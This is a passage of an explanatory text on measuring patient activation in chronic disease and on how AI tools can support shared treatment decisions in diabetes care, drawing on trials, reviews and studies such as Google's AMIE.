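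*Patient activation and self-management in patients with coronary heart disease* describes how to score patient activation from a questionnaire, which needs at least seven answers to be scored. The scorer averages the answers, multiplies the average by 13 and uses a table to convert the result to a score from 0 to 100. Three cut-offs divide the scores into four levels.

| Level | Score | Typical patient |
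|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0 or less | Feels overwhelmed and unprepared to play an active part |
| 2 | 47.1 to 55.1 | Lacks knowledge and confidence |
| 3 | 55.2 to 67.0 | Has begun to act but lacks the skill and confidence to keep going |
| 4 | 67.1 or more | Has adopted many healthy habits but may lose them under stress |

### Why one score often gives the wrong level

Every questionnaire score contains some error. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences, and Altshuler, Plaksin and colleagues (2016), in *Transforming the Patient Role to Achieve Better Outcomes*, put it at 0.73 to 0.84 for the 13-statement PAM. The other number needed is the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores spread. It was 10.8 among the Dutch patients whom Bos-Touwen, Schuurmans and colleagues (2015) surveyed for *Patient and Disease Characteristics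 Associated with Activation for Self-Management*, and 16.8 among the American adults in Smith, Pandit and colleagues' *The Role of Patient Activation in Preferences for Shared Decision Making* (2015). With a value in between, 14, and the best reliability, the typical error in one person's score is:

14 × √(1 − 0.84) = 14 × 0.4 = 5.6 points

Level 2 is only eight points wide. Because the conversion table skips some values, the scores a person can get within it run from 47.4 to 52.9, a span of 5.5 points, which is less than the typical error. Among patients in level 2, one whose true activation is exactly in the middle is the least likely to be misplaced. If errors follow a bell curve, her chance of landing in the right level is as follows.

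| Standard deviation | Reliability | Typical error | Chance of landing in level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 | 0.84 | 4.3 points | 65% |
| 14 | 0.84 | 5.6 points | 53% |
| 16.8 | 0.84 | 6.7 points | 45% |
| 14 | 0.73 | 7.3 points | 42% |

So the score places her little better than a coin toss would, and its errors are about as likely to be too high as too low. The PAM does much better at the extremes. Hibbard's team interviewed the five lowest and five highest scorers from an early test. Three judges who didn't know the scores sorted the transcripts into low and high, and 25 of their 30 judgments were correct.

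Insignia Health, which markets the questionnaire, calls even a one-point change meaningful on its page *Patient Activation Measure® (PAM®)*. That may hold for the average of several hundred patients, because the errors in their scores largely cancel out. It can't be right for one patient, because with a typical error of 5.6 points, two scores from someone who had not changed would differ by about six points on average.

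The individual answers are often more useful than the total. Hibbard's team suggested that clinicians look for the point where a patient stops agreeing strongly, and start the conversation there. If the woman with diabetes is sure of her role but unsure what her tablets do, the clinician knows what to explain, whatever her level. Nurses in Scotland worked in a similar way with people recovering from a stroke. *Development and evaluation of a nurse-led, tailored stroke self-management intervention* (Kidd, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) describes how the PAM was combined with goal-setting and a style of interviewing that draws out a patient's own reasons for change. Nurse and patient then wrote an action plan together.

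### What a high score predicts

Hibbard and Greene's 2013 review, *What The Evidence Shows About Patient Activation*, found growing evidence that people with high patient activation scores tend to have better health and better experiences of care, but little evidence about costs. Later observational studies linked high scores to fewer emergency visits and hospital admissions. In a study Greene led of patients with various conditions, higher activation predicted 9 of 13 health outcomes, and lower costs, two years later. Thinakaran, Ahern and colleagues cite that study in their 2025 review of the evidence on type 2 diabetes, *Association between patient activation, self-management behaviours and clinical outcomes in adults*.

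That review covers 21 studies with 13,416 participants. It gives moderate evidence that more activated patients have lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The evidence is very limited for diet and exercise, and inconclusive for weight, blood pressure and taking medication. No study linked higher activation to worse results.

But in 15 of the 21 studies, researchers measured activation and health at the same time, so they couldn't tell which came first. A woman whose blood sugar is steady will find it easy to agree that she can manage her diabetes. In the original American survey, people who called their health excellent averaged 69 on the PAM, and those who called it poor averaged 54. Of the three best studies that followed patients' blood sugar over time, two found a link with activation and one didn't.

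A correlation between activation scores and health is enough for a clinic deciding whom to phone first, because the score only has to identify patients likely to have health problems, for whatever reason. A clinic that pays for coaching to raise scores is also relying on higher scores to cause better health.

### Whether raising activation improves health

The most favourable evidence comes from *Effects of Patient Activation Intervention on Chronic Diseases* (2020), a meta-analysis of 26 randomised trials. The interventions lowered HbA1c by 0.31 standard deviations and depression by 0.16, and raised activation by 0.33, which are small to moderate effects. In most of the trials, knowing who received the intervention could have affected patients' care or how researchers measured the results. This risk is greatest for outcomes that patients rate themselves.

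*A systematic review and meta-analysis of patient activation* (Cuevas, Heitkemper and colleagues, 2021) pooled seven randomised trials that measured activation at six months with the 13-statement PAM. It reported no significant change, with a mean difference of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.47). That interval excludes zero, so the change was significant by the usual test, but if the units are PAM points, it was far too small to matter.

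When an intervention improves health, activation may not be the reason, because a coaching programme also provides information, phone calls and someone who notices when a patient stops taking her tablets. In *A patient activation intervention in primary care for patients with chronic pain*, a randomised trial, depression and overall health improved although activation did not rise. In *Improving Clinical Patient Activation and Strengthening Health Outcomes*, a non-randomised study, activation rose but blood pressure and cholesterol ended up no different from the control group's. *Motivational interviewing for reducing rehospitalisation and improving patient activation*, a randomised trial in heart failure and chronic lung disease, detected no effect of the interviews on activation.

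*Patient activation and Type 2 diabetes mellitus self-management*, another meta-analysis, calls activation a reliable tool for improving clinical outcomes, but these trials don't support so strong a claim. Thinakaran and colleagues conclude more cautiously that nobody has yet established a causal link in type 2 diabetes. A developer can reasonably use activation to decide what kind of help to offer, but shouldn't promise better blood sugar because users' activation scores went up.

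### Fitting the help to the score

Hibbard, Greene and Tusler (2009), in *Improving the Outcomes of Disease Management by Tailoring Care*, tested whether coaches do better when they know a patient's level. They compared two call centres of LifeMasters, an American company whose nurses coached people with chronic diseases by phone. In one centre, coaches saw the PAM scores and adapted what they asked of each patient:

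- **Level 1:** noticing and understanding her own habits
- **Level 2:** small changes, such as smaller portions or taking the stairs
- **Level 3:** new habits, such as 30 minutes of exercise three times a week, and practice in solving problems
- **Level 4:** preparing for relapses and unfamiliar situations

Coaches in the other centre gave the company's usual education and did not see the scores.

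Patients who received tailored coaching improved more in activation, LDL cholesterol and diastolic blood pressure than patients at the other centre. HbA1c did not differ between the centres. Monthly hospital admissions in the tailored group fell by about one for every 50 patients, a larger fall than at the other centre. The researchers valued this reduction at $145 per patient per month, but that figure includes any reduction that would have happened without tailoring and leaves out the programme's cost.

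The comparison has other weaknesses. The study did not randomly assign patients to the centres. A large client left LifeMasters, which left the researchers without data on hospital and doctor visits for 93% of the original control group. They brought in 906 replacements. Only 357 patients across both centres completed three PAM surveys. Hibbard also had an ownership interest in Insignia Health. The results make tailoring plausible and worth testing in a randomised trial.

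The coaches who saw the scores spent more time with patients at low levels, although their instructions didn't require it. Coaches in the other centre gave everyone about the same amount of time.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has used the PAM on a much larger scale. The Health Foundation's *Independent evaluation of the feasibility of using the Patient Activation Measure* describes a two-year project that the charity ran with NHS England, in which six healthcare organisations tried out the PAM. The NHS uses the scores to tailor support and to judge how well services perform. Thinakaran and colleagues doubt that the evidence currently justifies either use in type 2 diabetes.

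*Health coaching for people with long-term conditions and multimorbidity* reports that 35,000 people with long-term conditions in Islington, London, were sent the patient activation questionnaire and 12,270 returned it, leaving 65% without a score. People who feel overwhelmed by their illness are probably less likely to fill in a form, so a service that offers extra help to low scorers may miss many of the people it is meant for. A tool that assesses activation when users sign up will have the same problem, so it should contact users who don't answer.

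### What the patient wants

The Control Preferences Scale is a single question with five possible answers, ranging from the patient making the decision herself, through sharing it, to leaving it to the doctor. Altshuler and colleagues asked a similar question of people with type 2 diabetes in New York's public hospitals, in a trial of a course on talking to clinicians. They recorded activation and preference for control as separate outcomes.

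How much responsibility patients can take is only loosely related to how much they want. Smith and colleagues asked 3,400 American adults whether they thought it beneficial for patients to share in each of six medical decisions. The table shows the percentage who said yes for each decision.

| Decision | Level 1 | Level 4 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle changes | 63% | 78% | 72% |
| Choosing between treatment approaches | 56% | 66% | 60% |
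| Preventive screening | 48% | 65% | 59% |
| Choosing between drugs | 50% | 62% | 58% |
| Choosing a specialist | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Whether a diagnostic test is necessary | 50% | 59% | 53% |

After the researchers allowed for age, income, education and health, the most activated people were still more likely than the least activated to see a benefit in four of the six decisions. But the differences are too small to predict what any one person wants. Half of the people at level 1 thought patients should share in choosing between drugs, compared with 62% of those at level 4. The survey also asked about patients in general, and someone who approves of sharing in principle may still want her own doctor to decide.

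The answers also varied with the decision, so a general question about involvement won't reveal much about what a patient wants. The woman with diabetes may want full control over what she eats but no say in which blood test comes next.

Clinicians often fail to give patients the role they want. *A randomized controlled trial of shared decision-making treatment planning process* tested a planning process with 109 breast cancer patients. Patients felt they had played the role they preferred in only 53% of cases with the process and 54% without it.

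### Time, money and blame

A patient can be able and willing to manage her care but not have the time. Treatment burden is the work a patient has to do for her care and the effect of that work on the rest of her life. Suppose an app's daily plan for the bus driver includes four blood sugar readings at three minutes each, ten minutes of logging meals and a 25-minute walk. This takes 47 minutes a day, or nearly five and a half hours a week, not counting time spent picking up prescriptions or sitting in waiting rooms.

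A patient might skip her meal log when she works a split shift. If an AI health app treats this as low motivation, it will probably send more reminders, which add to her work. None of the 13 statements in the Patient Activation Measure (PAM) mentions time or money, so a low score can't show that she has too much to do. Dropping the meal log might help her more than a lesson on why it matters.

Patients with money worries tend to have lower activation scores. Bos-Touwen and colleagues surveyed 1,154 patients and found that those in serious financial distress scored about 4.3 points lower than those with no money worries. People with a college or university education scored 4.4 points higher than those with the least schooling. Depression, poor physical health and weak social support were also associated with lower activation. In the original American survey, people with household incomes under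 $15,000 scored nine points lower on average than those with incomes of $75,000 or more, a gap wider than the entire range of scores in level 2.

These differences support the serious criticism that activation scores treat a shortage of resources as a personal failing. The PAM's wording strengthens this criticism. A woman whose employer decides when she eats may hesitate to agree that managing her diabetes is ultimately up to her. Her answer could be accurate, yet it lowers her score. If a health system judges clinics by their patients' activation, clinics in poor areas may look worse for reasons they can't control.

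But poverty is far from a full explanation of low scores. Together, the characteristics that Bos-Touwen and colleagues found to matter, including financial distress, accounted for only 16% of the variation in scores. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 38% of people with incomes under $15,000 were at the highest level of activation. *Influencing factors of patient activation in chronic diseases*, a systematic review, sorts the influences on activation into five groups, from the individual to public policy, so the cause of a low score may not lie in the patient.

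Defenders of the measure reply that ignoring activation is harder on disadvantaged patients. Hibbard and Greene (2013), in *engaged patients translate to better outcomes and costs*, discuss American health plans that use charges or bonuses to change patients' behaviour. They argue that activated patients will collect the bonuses and avoid the charges, while less activated patients will more often pay the charges without changing their behaviour. They think building skills and confidence can work for everyone.

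Their reply is convincing as long as a low score leads to help, but less so when the help is the wrong kind. A woman who can't afford test strips needs strips, and coaching her to be more confident would treat her lack of money as a personal failing. A clinic or tool therefore has to find out why a score is low before deciding what to offer.

### What an AI tool can infer and what it should ask

Besides a patient's 13 answers, an AI tool may see glucose readings, repeat prescriptions, messages and hours of use. Two trials suggest that heavy use is not a sign of activation. A patient may open an app every night because she is frightened, for example. *A systematic review of the effect of personal health records* describes a New York hospital trial in which patients who logged in to an online portal at least twice were not significantly more activated than the rest. *The effects of a digital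 health intervention on patient activation* reports a trial with kidney patients in which time spent on the programme had no clear relationship with changes in activation.

A patient's past behaviour is better evidence than her PAM score of whether she can handle a particular task. If the woman has followed her plan exactly for her last four low readings, she can probably handle the next one, even if her PAM score is low. Failures are harder to interpret because a missing reading could mean a faulty sensor, a double shift, a lack of money or lost confidence, and these look the same in the data.

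The tool should ask her outright about:

- how much of a decision she wants to make herself, for each kind of decision
- what got in the way when she skipped something
- how much time she can give to her diabetes in an ordinary week, and which task she would drop first
- whether cost ever makes her go without treatment
- who helps her, and whether she wants them involved

The tool also has to decide what to tell the patient about its assessment of her. Patients Know Best's *Patient Activation Measures (PAM)*, guidance from a company that supplies online health records, advises that clinicians need not always disclose scores, because patients at levels 1 and 2 may lose motivation. That concern is fair, but if a hidden score changes how the tool treats her, she cannot correct it, and a score with a typical error of 5.6 points will often need correcting. The tool could leave out the number and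 explain what it plans to do, such as setting smaller goals and checking in more often, so that she can object.

Patients with low scores should get more support. Insignia Health recommends more frequent contact for people at level 1, with fewer and simpler goals so that the added contact doesn't give them more work. Some evidence suggests they also gain the most. In the kidney trial, people who started with low activation gained 6.6 points more over 20 weeks than similar people in the control group, while those who started with high activation gained no more than their controls.

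Measurement error is another reason to lean towards giving more support. If the score is too low, the woman gets a few calls she didn't need and can ask for fewer. If it's too high, the tool leaves her alone with a problem she can't handle, and she may not know to ask for help. The tool can reduce its support later, as her skill grows.

A low activation score does not mean that a patient lacks decision-making capacity, so it is not a reason to take decisions away from her. If she scores 46, the tool might reduce her goals to one, check in twice a week and arrange a call from a nurse, but she would still choose between an injection and a tablet.

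## Making a treatment decision together when an AI tool takes part

Charles and colleagues' conditions for a shared decision don't tell a doctor with a twenty-minute appointment what to say first. Glyn Elwyn, a physician who studies shared decision-making, and several colleagues wrote a model of the conversation in 2012 and revised it five years later. The revised version, which Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017) published as *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, has three parts:

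1. In team talk, the clinician tells the patient that she has a choice, offers to help her make it and asks about her goals.
2. In option talk, they compare the options, with the benefits and harms of each.
3. In decision talk, they work out what matters most to her now that she knows the options, and choose on that basis.

They can return to an earlier step or spread the steps over several visits. The 2012 version called the first step "choice talk". The new name reflects a worry that patients who are told they have a choice may feel the doctor is leaving them to make it alone.

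Elwyn and colleagues developed the model through consultation, not a trial. They asked 19 experts for comments and surveyed 153 people with an interest in the subject, only seven of whom described themselves as patients. They then surveyed 316 British and American doctors, of whom 67% found the model easy to understand and 59% thought it could help in practice. The model is therefore a teaching device that many doctors find sensible. It is also a convenient list of the points at which an AI tool can help or get in the way.

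### Team talk

The bus driver's tablets no longer control her blood sugar. In team talk, her doctor tells her that she has several reasonable options, offers to help her choose, and asks what she wants from treatment. He should learn at this stage what she does for a living. A doctor who already has a drug in mind can easily skip team talk and start explaining the drug.

Before the visit, a tool supplied by the clinic could tell her that a choice is coming, ask about her job, her past lows and her worries, and send the doctor a short note. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with several long-term conditions. Some complained that they saw a different doctor each time and spent most of a ten-minute appointment repeating their history. Some suggested that patients should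 get an AI tool's output in advance.

During the visit, the doctor still has to ask what the patient has already learned. The cardiologist Harlan Krumholz has proposed that doctors open with "What have you learned so far, and what do you think it means?" (Elwyn, 2026, *Your Doctor Is Being Told to Listen*). This question prompts the patient to share a consumer chatbot's advice without making her defend it. If she goes home undecided, a tool can remind her that she still has a decision to make and make her goals available at the next appointment.

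One danger is that a patient asks a chatbot "What's the best treatment for me?" before the visit and arrives with a single answer, unaware that she has a choice. Another is that the doctor treats the tool's note on her preferences as her final decision. If the note includes "afraid of needles", he may rule out the injection and insulin before she has heard about either.

An early preference can steer a decision in this way without any AI. In *Making sense of diabetes medication decisions*, Kunneman, Branda and colleagues (2021) interviewed a bus driver who had been refusing insulin. Her clinician mentioned a couple of other drugs and then settled on glyburide, an older tablet that, like insulin, can push blood sugar too low. Glyburide could therefore be a poor alternative for someone with her job, but she would not know that unless someone compared the drugs with her.

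### Option talk

Kunneman and colleagues tested a set of cards that the Mayo Clinic had developed for comparing diabetes drugs. Each card covers one topic: weight change, daily routine, blood sugar levels, daily testing, low blood sugar or cost. The patient and clinician decide together which cards to look at and in what order. The bus driver would probably pick low blood sugar first. One patient in the trial picked cost and found that a drug her clinician thought very good cost $9 a day, while her current one cost ten cents. She thought the clinician had also learned something.

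On such cards, clinicians should give the actual numbers out of 100 for each option, because "this drug halves your risk" could mean a fall from 40 in 100 people to 20, or from 2 to 1.

An AI tool can help before, during and after the visit. Before the visit, it can explain each option in plain language, though the clinician still has to confirm which options are medically reasonable. During the visit, it can tailor the comparison to the patient. The prototype that Spurway and colleagues showed their interviewees compared antidepressants for "Janet", an invented patient, and described how each drug would probably affect her depression and her other conditions. After the visit, the patient can go over the comparison again. One patient in the trial of the cards decided against a change, reread her handout a few days later, and phoned the clinic to say she was ready. A tool that answers questions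 at home makes it easier for patients to reconsider in this way.

An accurate comparison can still mislead. The review *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* reports the average fall in HbA1c for two kinds of drug, both in trials and in ordinary care.

| Drug | Fall in trials | Fall in ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Injections of the GLP-1 type | 1.30 points | 0.52 points |
| Tablets of the DPP-4 type | 0.68 points | 0.51 points |

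In trials the injection looks almost twice as strong as the tablet, but in ordinary care the two look about equal. According to the review, differences in how reliably people take their medication explain about three-quarters of the gap between trials and practice. Nobody randomised the patients in ordinary care, so the last column doesn't prove that the drugs work equally well there, and blood sugar isn't the only reason to take either. But a chatbot that quotes the trial figures would be predicting the bus driver's results as if she injected as reliably as a trial volunteer. She and her doctor can judge better than the chatbot whether she will, and they should discuss it before they compare the drugs' strength.

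Language is another obstacle. One of the 18 British interviewees asked what HbA1c and a "unit" of alcohol meant. Others worried about patients who speak little English or aren't used to reading graphs. They wanted a doctor to explain the output and say where the data came from.

As'ad, Faran and Joharji (2025), in *AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)*, argue that the usual technical explanations of AI don't meet this need. A chart of which variables influenced a prediction helps a developer find errors, but a patient wants to know why the result matters for her. They propose adding a language model that explains predictions and guidelines in a way that suits her circumstances and reading level, and illustrate this with an invented stroke patient. The proposal is attractive, but a language model can write a convincing reason for a recommendation that has little to do with how the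 prediction was made, so a clinician would also need to see the underlying figures.

### Decision talk

The suggested opening for the third step is "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision". This comes last because people often can't answer it before they have compared the options. The bus driver may start out thinking that she hates needles, then find after comparing the drugs that she minds a weekly injection much less than the risk of low blood sugar while driving.

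Krumholz expects future AI systems to find out a patient's priorities and recommend whatever fits them best. Elwyn objects that this assumes the priorities are already formed. He argues that in new or complicated decisions, people form their preferences while they weigh the options, and that they do this best with someone who knows them and has seen how other patients fared.

He sees a smaller job for AI, helping patients rehearse for the visit. Beforehand, the woman can ask a chatbot to help her think through what she would give up with each drug, what worries her and what a good result would look like in her life, and write down the answers. During the visit, the tool has less to do, mainly recording the choice and the reasons for it. Those reasons show when to reopen the decision. If she chose the tablet because she drives, the choice needs another look when she retires. After the visit,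 the tool can check that the record matches what she thinks she agreed to.

Patients seem to favour a similar division. For *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, Martini, Dhaliwal and colleagues surveyed 48 adults with diabetes in New Zealand. Respondents rated AI's usefulness for interpreting their data at 4.4 out of 5. For deciding on treatment, 35% preferred a health professional and 19% preferred AI. For reflecting on their goals and values, 48% preferred a professional and 19% preferred AI. People with a stronger relationship with their clinician were less inclined to want AI in treatment decisions. The sample was small, mostly female and fairly young, so the percentages are rough.

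Decision talk can go wrong when a recommendation appears on the screen too early. Some of the people Spurway and colleagues interviewed feared that doctors would feel pressure to go along with the algorithm even when they disagreed. Others thought it would usefully remind doctors of something they had forgotten, such as a kidney problem. The same screen could have both effects, because a warning about the patient's kidneys corrects the comparison of treatments, while marking a drug "recommended" may end it.

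### Whose values are in the ranking?

The ethicist Rosalind McDougall made the best-known argument about such recommendations in 2019, in *Computer Knows Best?* Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments for individual patients. Ranking treatments requires a standard for what makes one better than another, such as how long patients survive. Choosing that standard is a value judgement, since some patients would give up some survival time for a better quality of life. If the developers fix the standard and nobody can see it, the doctor and patient start their discussion from a ranking based on someone else's values. This would return medicine to paternalism, with the computer's ranking replacing the doctor's judgement of what is best for the patient.

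A small calculation with the bus driver's three options shows how this works. Suppose a tool scores each drug out of ten on three criteria. (The scores are invented.)

| Drug | Lowering blood sugar | Avoiding lows | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Weekly injection | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Daily tablet | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The tool multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest total first. Three sets of weights give three different winners:

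| Weights for blood sugar, lows and ease | Insulin | Weekly injection | Daily tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | **9.0** | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 5.6 | **7.2** | 6.6 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 4.5 | 6.5 | **7.5** |

The medical information is the same in every row. A patient who sees only "1. Insulin" can't tell that the tool gave no weight to low blood sugar, and her doctor may not be able to either.

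The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in the same year. He objected, among other things, that McDougall had confused advice with decisions, since Watson only advised and doctor and patient remained free to choose something else. He also thought McDougall had overlooked how far machine learning could fit medicine to the individual, because a system trained on enough patients could take account of differences that a general guideline leaves out.

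Di Nucci is right that a ranking doesn't take the decision away from anyone. But it affects the conversation, because the top option becomes the default and a patient who wants the third drug on the list has to argue for it. His point about personalisation addresses a different worry, because a system can predict very accurately how each drug would affect this particular woman without settling how much low blood sugar while driving matters compared with eye damage in twenty years.

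As a remedy, McDougall proposed "value-flexible" AI, which would ask about a patient's goals and rank the treatments accordingly. Elwyn's objection to Krumholz applies here too. If the tool asks a patient at the start how much each goal matters to her, it will record preferences she hasn't properly formed, and the calculated ranking will make them seem more authoritative than they are.

A better design would let her change the weights during option talk and see how the order of the options changes. She could then see that the tablet comes first only if she cares a great deal about convenience, and ask herself whether she does. If the order hardly changes whatever weights she tries, the decision may not depend much on her preferences, and the doctor can recommend the top-ranked option.

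Even when the weights are adjustable, the developer still chooses the criteria. If the tool leaves out cost, or keeping a driving licence, adjusting the weights cannot add it. Some of the British interviewees wondered whether drug companies might influence the tool, and one asked whether it was there to help patients or to save the health service money. A clinic that buys such a tool should ask the supplier which criteria it uses, who chose them and who paid.

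### What decision aids improve

Decision aids, the printed or on-screen tools that set out options with their benefits and harms, have a much longer track record than AI. A 2024 review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles evidence on treatments, covered 209 trials with about 107,000 people and some 70 kinds of decision. People who used an aid scored about 12 points out of 100 higher on knowledge of their options and judged the risks more accurately. They felt less conflict about the decision and were clearer about what mattered to them. The evidence on whether aids make people healthier is mixed.

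Trials in type 2 diabetes follow this pattern, with smaller gains. Branda, LeBlanc and colleagues (2013), in *Shared decision making for patients with type 2 diabetes*, randomised ten practices in Minnesota to use an aid about either diabetes drugs or statins, so that each practice served as a control for the other aid. Among patients who discussed diabetes drugs, those with the aid answered 57% of knowledge questions correctly straight after the visit, while those without it answered 33% correctly. Clinicians also made more effort to involve the patients who had the aid. Six months later the scores were 56% and 54%, though the control score came from only eight patients.

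The trial found no significant difference in blood sugar or in how reliably patients took their medication. It had 103 patients instead of the planned 240, so it could have detected only a large difference.

Kunneman and colleagues ran a larger trial of the Mayo cards, with 350 patients in 20 practices. Its results were:

- Patients with the cards answered 52% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% of the others.
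- On a 100-point scale of how far clinicians involved them, they scored 25, compared with 17.
- Visits took about the same time, 26 minutes with the cards and 28 without.
- The cards did not significantly change which treatments patients chose, how reliably they took them or how many reached the blood sugar target, which was 26% with the cards and 20% without.

Even with the cards, patients learned little and clinicians involved them little. The six knowledge questions were true-or-false, so guessing alone would give a score of about 50%. Such a small change in the conversation would be unlikely to have a visible effect on blood sugar a year later.

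The trial also can't rule out a useful effect. Average HbA1c ended 0.33 points lower with the cards, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.76 points lower to 0.10 points higher. A drop of 0.76 points would be more than patients in ordinary care typically get from a new drug. The researchers had planned to recruit 660 patients, and those they did recruit were already taking most of their medication. Kunneman and colleagues say the question remains open.

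*Shared decision making and patient-centeredness* (Wollny, Löffler and colleagues, 2021) describes a German trial of an intervention aimed at doctors. The trial included 108 general practitioners and 833 patients with poorly controlled diabetes. Trained colleagues visited the 54 doctors in the intervention group for about an hour to discuss difficult cases and introduce a computer-based decision aid. Only 10 of these doctors accepted the offer of a further workshop. Over two years, patients' ratings of how much decisions were shared fell by about three points out of 45 in both groups. Blood sugar improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

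This trial can't show whether sharing decisions lowers blood sugar, because the patients of trained doctors noticed no more sharing than the other patients did. It does suggest that one visit from a colleague is too little to change how a doctor talks to patients. A clinic that gives its doctors an AI tool and an hour of instruction should expect a similar result.

Reviews of the research are also discouraging. The diabetes meta-analysis found little link between shared decision-making and adherence or blood sugar. *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* cites a review of 23 studies across conditions, which found moderate evidence that shared decision-making has no effect on adherence.

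### Is blood sugar the right test?

A preference-sensitive decision has, by definition, no single best option, so there is no strong reason to expect better average blood sugar when patients choose for themselves. Suppose ten bus drivers would all get the drug that lowers blood sugar most if they had no real conversation about the choice, but four of them would choose a weaker drug that rarely causes low blood sugar if they did. The group's average HbA1c would be higher with the conversations, and a trial that measured only HbA1c would count them as a failure even though they led to better decisions.

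This argument can be too convenient. Supporters of shared decision-making have often promised that patients who choose their own treatment will stick to it, and if so, that should show up in pharmacy records. Anyone who pays for a decision aid or an AI tool can fairly ask for evidence of the benefit the seller promised. Health outcomes are also a safety check, since an aid that led many patients to choose badly controlled diabetes without understanding the consequences would be harmful even if they were satisfied.

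The most direct test of shared decision-making is whether the patient understood the options and got the one that suited her. Measuring blood sugar and adherence is a fair way to test claims about improving them, and it can also show harm. Kunneman and colleagues propose studying patients whose treatment plainly doesn't suit them, such as those who are dissatisfied, overburdened or not taking their drugs, and measuring how well the new treatment fits into their lives. These patients have the most to gain from a better conversation, including better blood sugar control. They are also the hardest to recruit, because joining a trial takes time and energy that they already lack for their treatment.

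### AI tools tested with patients

Few researchers have tested whether AI improves shared decisions. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026), in *AI and shared decision-making*, searched three databases for articles published up to June 2025. They report 78 relevant publications in their results section but 66 in their abstract. Thirty were conceptual papers and 20 were observational studies, mostly of what doctors and patients thought about AI. Only six were experiments, and only six dealt with large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The review calls AI promising for shared decisions, but the support for this is mostly argument rather than experimental evidence.

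An early randomised trial, published by Prakash Jayakumar and colleagues in 2021, had encouraging results. It included 129 people with knee arthritis who were considering a knee replacement. One group used a decision aid that combined educational material, an exercise to clarify preferences and a machine-learning estimate of how much the operation would help each patient. The other group received only educational material. Patients who used the aid scored 20 points higher out of 100 on how well informed their decisions were, and they reported more shared decision-making. A few months later, their knee function was about five points better out of 100. But the aid added both the exercise and the estimate, so the trial cannot show how much the AI contributed. The system also predates chatbots that can hold a conversation.

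The most prominent recent study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI tool for preparing for visits at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. The tool, Google's AMIE, is built on the company's Gemini models and interviews patients by text. Patients with a new complaint chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. It asked about their symptoms, let them correct its summary of their answers, and presented possible diagnoses to discuss. Their doctor received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it.

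This preprint covered 100 completed chats. The Lancet published the study in October, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that 98 of the 114 people enrolled completed both the chat and the appointment. The supervising physicians never needed to stop a chat for safety, but they made corrections or additions in up to six chats and found one statement that AMIE had made up. The transcript helped the doctor prepare for 33 of the 44 visits for which the doctor had read it.

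Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE's conclusions with the diagnosis in the patient's chart eight weeks later. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which were which rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the doctors' overall, but they found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money, and these are areas where a patient's circumstances matter most.

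In the announcement *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, Schaekermann (2026), a Google researcher who helped lead the study, went further than its design allows. The study had no comparison group, and patients might have felt equally well prepared after filling in a paper form or talking to a nurse. The supervising physician also spoke to each patient straight after the chat, to answer questions and correct errors, before the patient rated the experience. Some of the goodwill towards AMIE may therefore have been towards that doctor.

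The comparison with doctors has a similar problem. The doctors could see AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit, so their own diagnoses, and perhaps the final ones in the charts, weren't independent of it.

The study also enrolled only existing patients of the clinic whose main language was English and who had a single complaint and a computer to chat on. It excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. Google's parent company funded it. Within these limits, the study is good evidence that a closely supervised AI can take a history from such patients without obvious harm.

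The AMIE study did not test shared treatment decisions. AMIE wrote a full treatment plan for each patient, but the researchers used these plans only for their own analysis and did not show them to patients or doctors. For the bus driver, the study supports the note her doctor reads before team talk but provides little evidence about option talk or decision talk.

A note written by AI also needs checking. Diaz (2026) reports in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that another Google system, a personal health agent, did better than the company's general Gemini assistant on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries. At that rate, a doctor who reads twenty such summaries a day would see three or four with safety gaps.

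### Patients who prepare with a chatbot

Most people who consult AI before a visit do so without a physician's supervision. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well this works in a randomised study (Nature Medicine, 2026). They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

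When the researchers gave the chatbots the full descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than the control group. Many left out important details, and the chatbots' replies mixed good and bad suggestions, which users couldn't tell apart.

Current models are far more capable than the ones in that study. But those chatbots already had most of the medical knowledge they needed, and the exchange between person and machine is what failed. Better models may help by asking more questions. To claim that they do, a developer has to test the tool with ordinary users, since high scores on written cases would have wrongly predicted success in Bean's study. Another limitation of the study is that participants acted out invented situations, and real patients know their own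 symptoms better.

Elwyn's advice to patients avoids part of this problem, because it assumes that they already have a fairly clear diagnosis. He suggests that they:

- ask the chatbot for a short list of reasonable options instead of the best treatment
- ask which option has the strongest research behind it and which trade-offs matter most to patients
- tell it their age, other health problems and what they want to be able to do
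- tell it to rely only on sources that doctors trust, such as clinical guidelines, and ask how sure it is
- open the appointment by asking permission to share what they have learned

Elwyn recommends three questions for the appointment: what the options are, what the possible benefits and harms of each are, and how likely those are for someone like the patient. He says research has shown that these questions change consultations, with or without AI.

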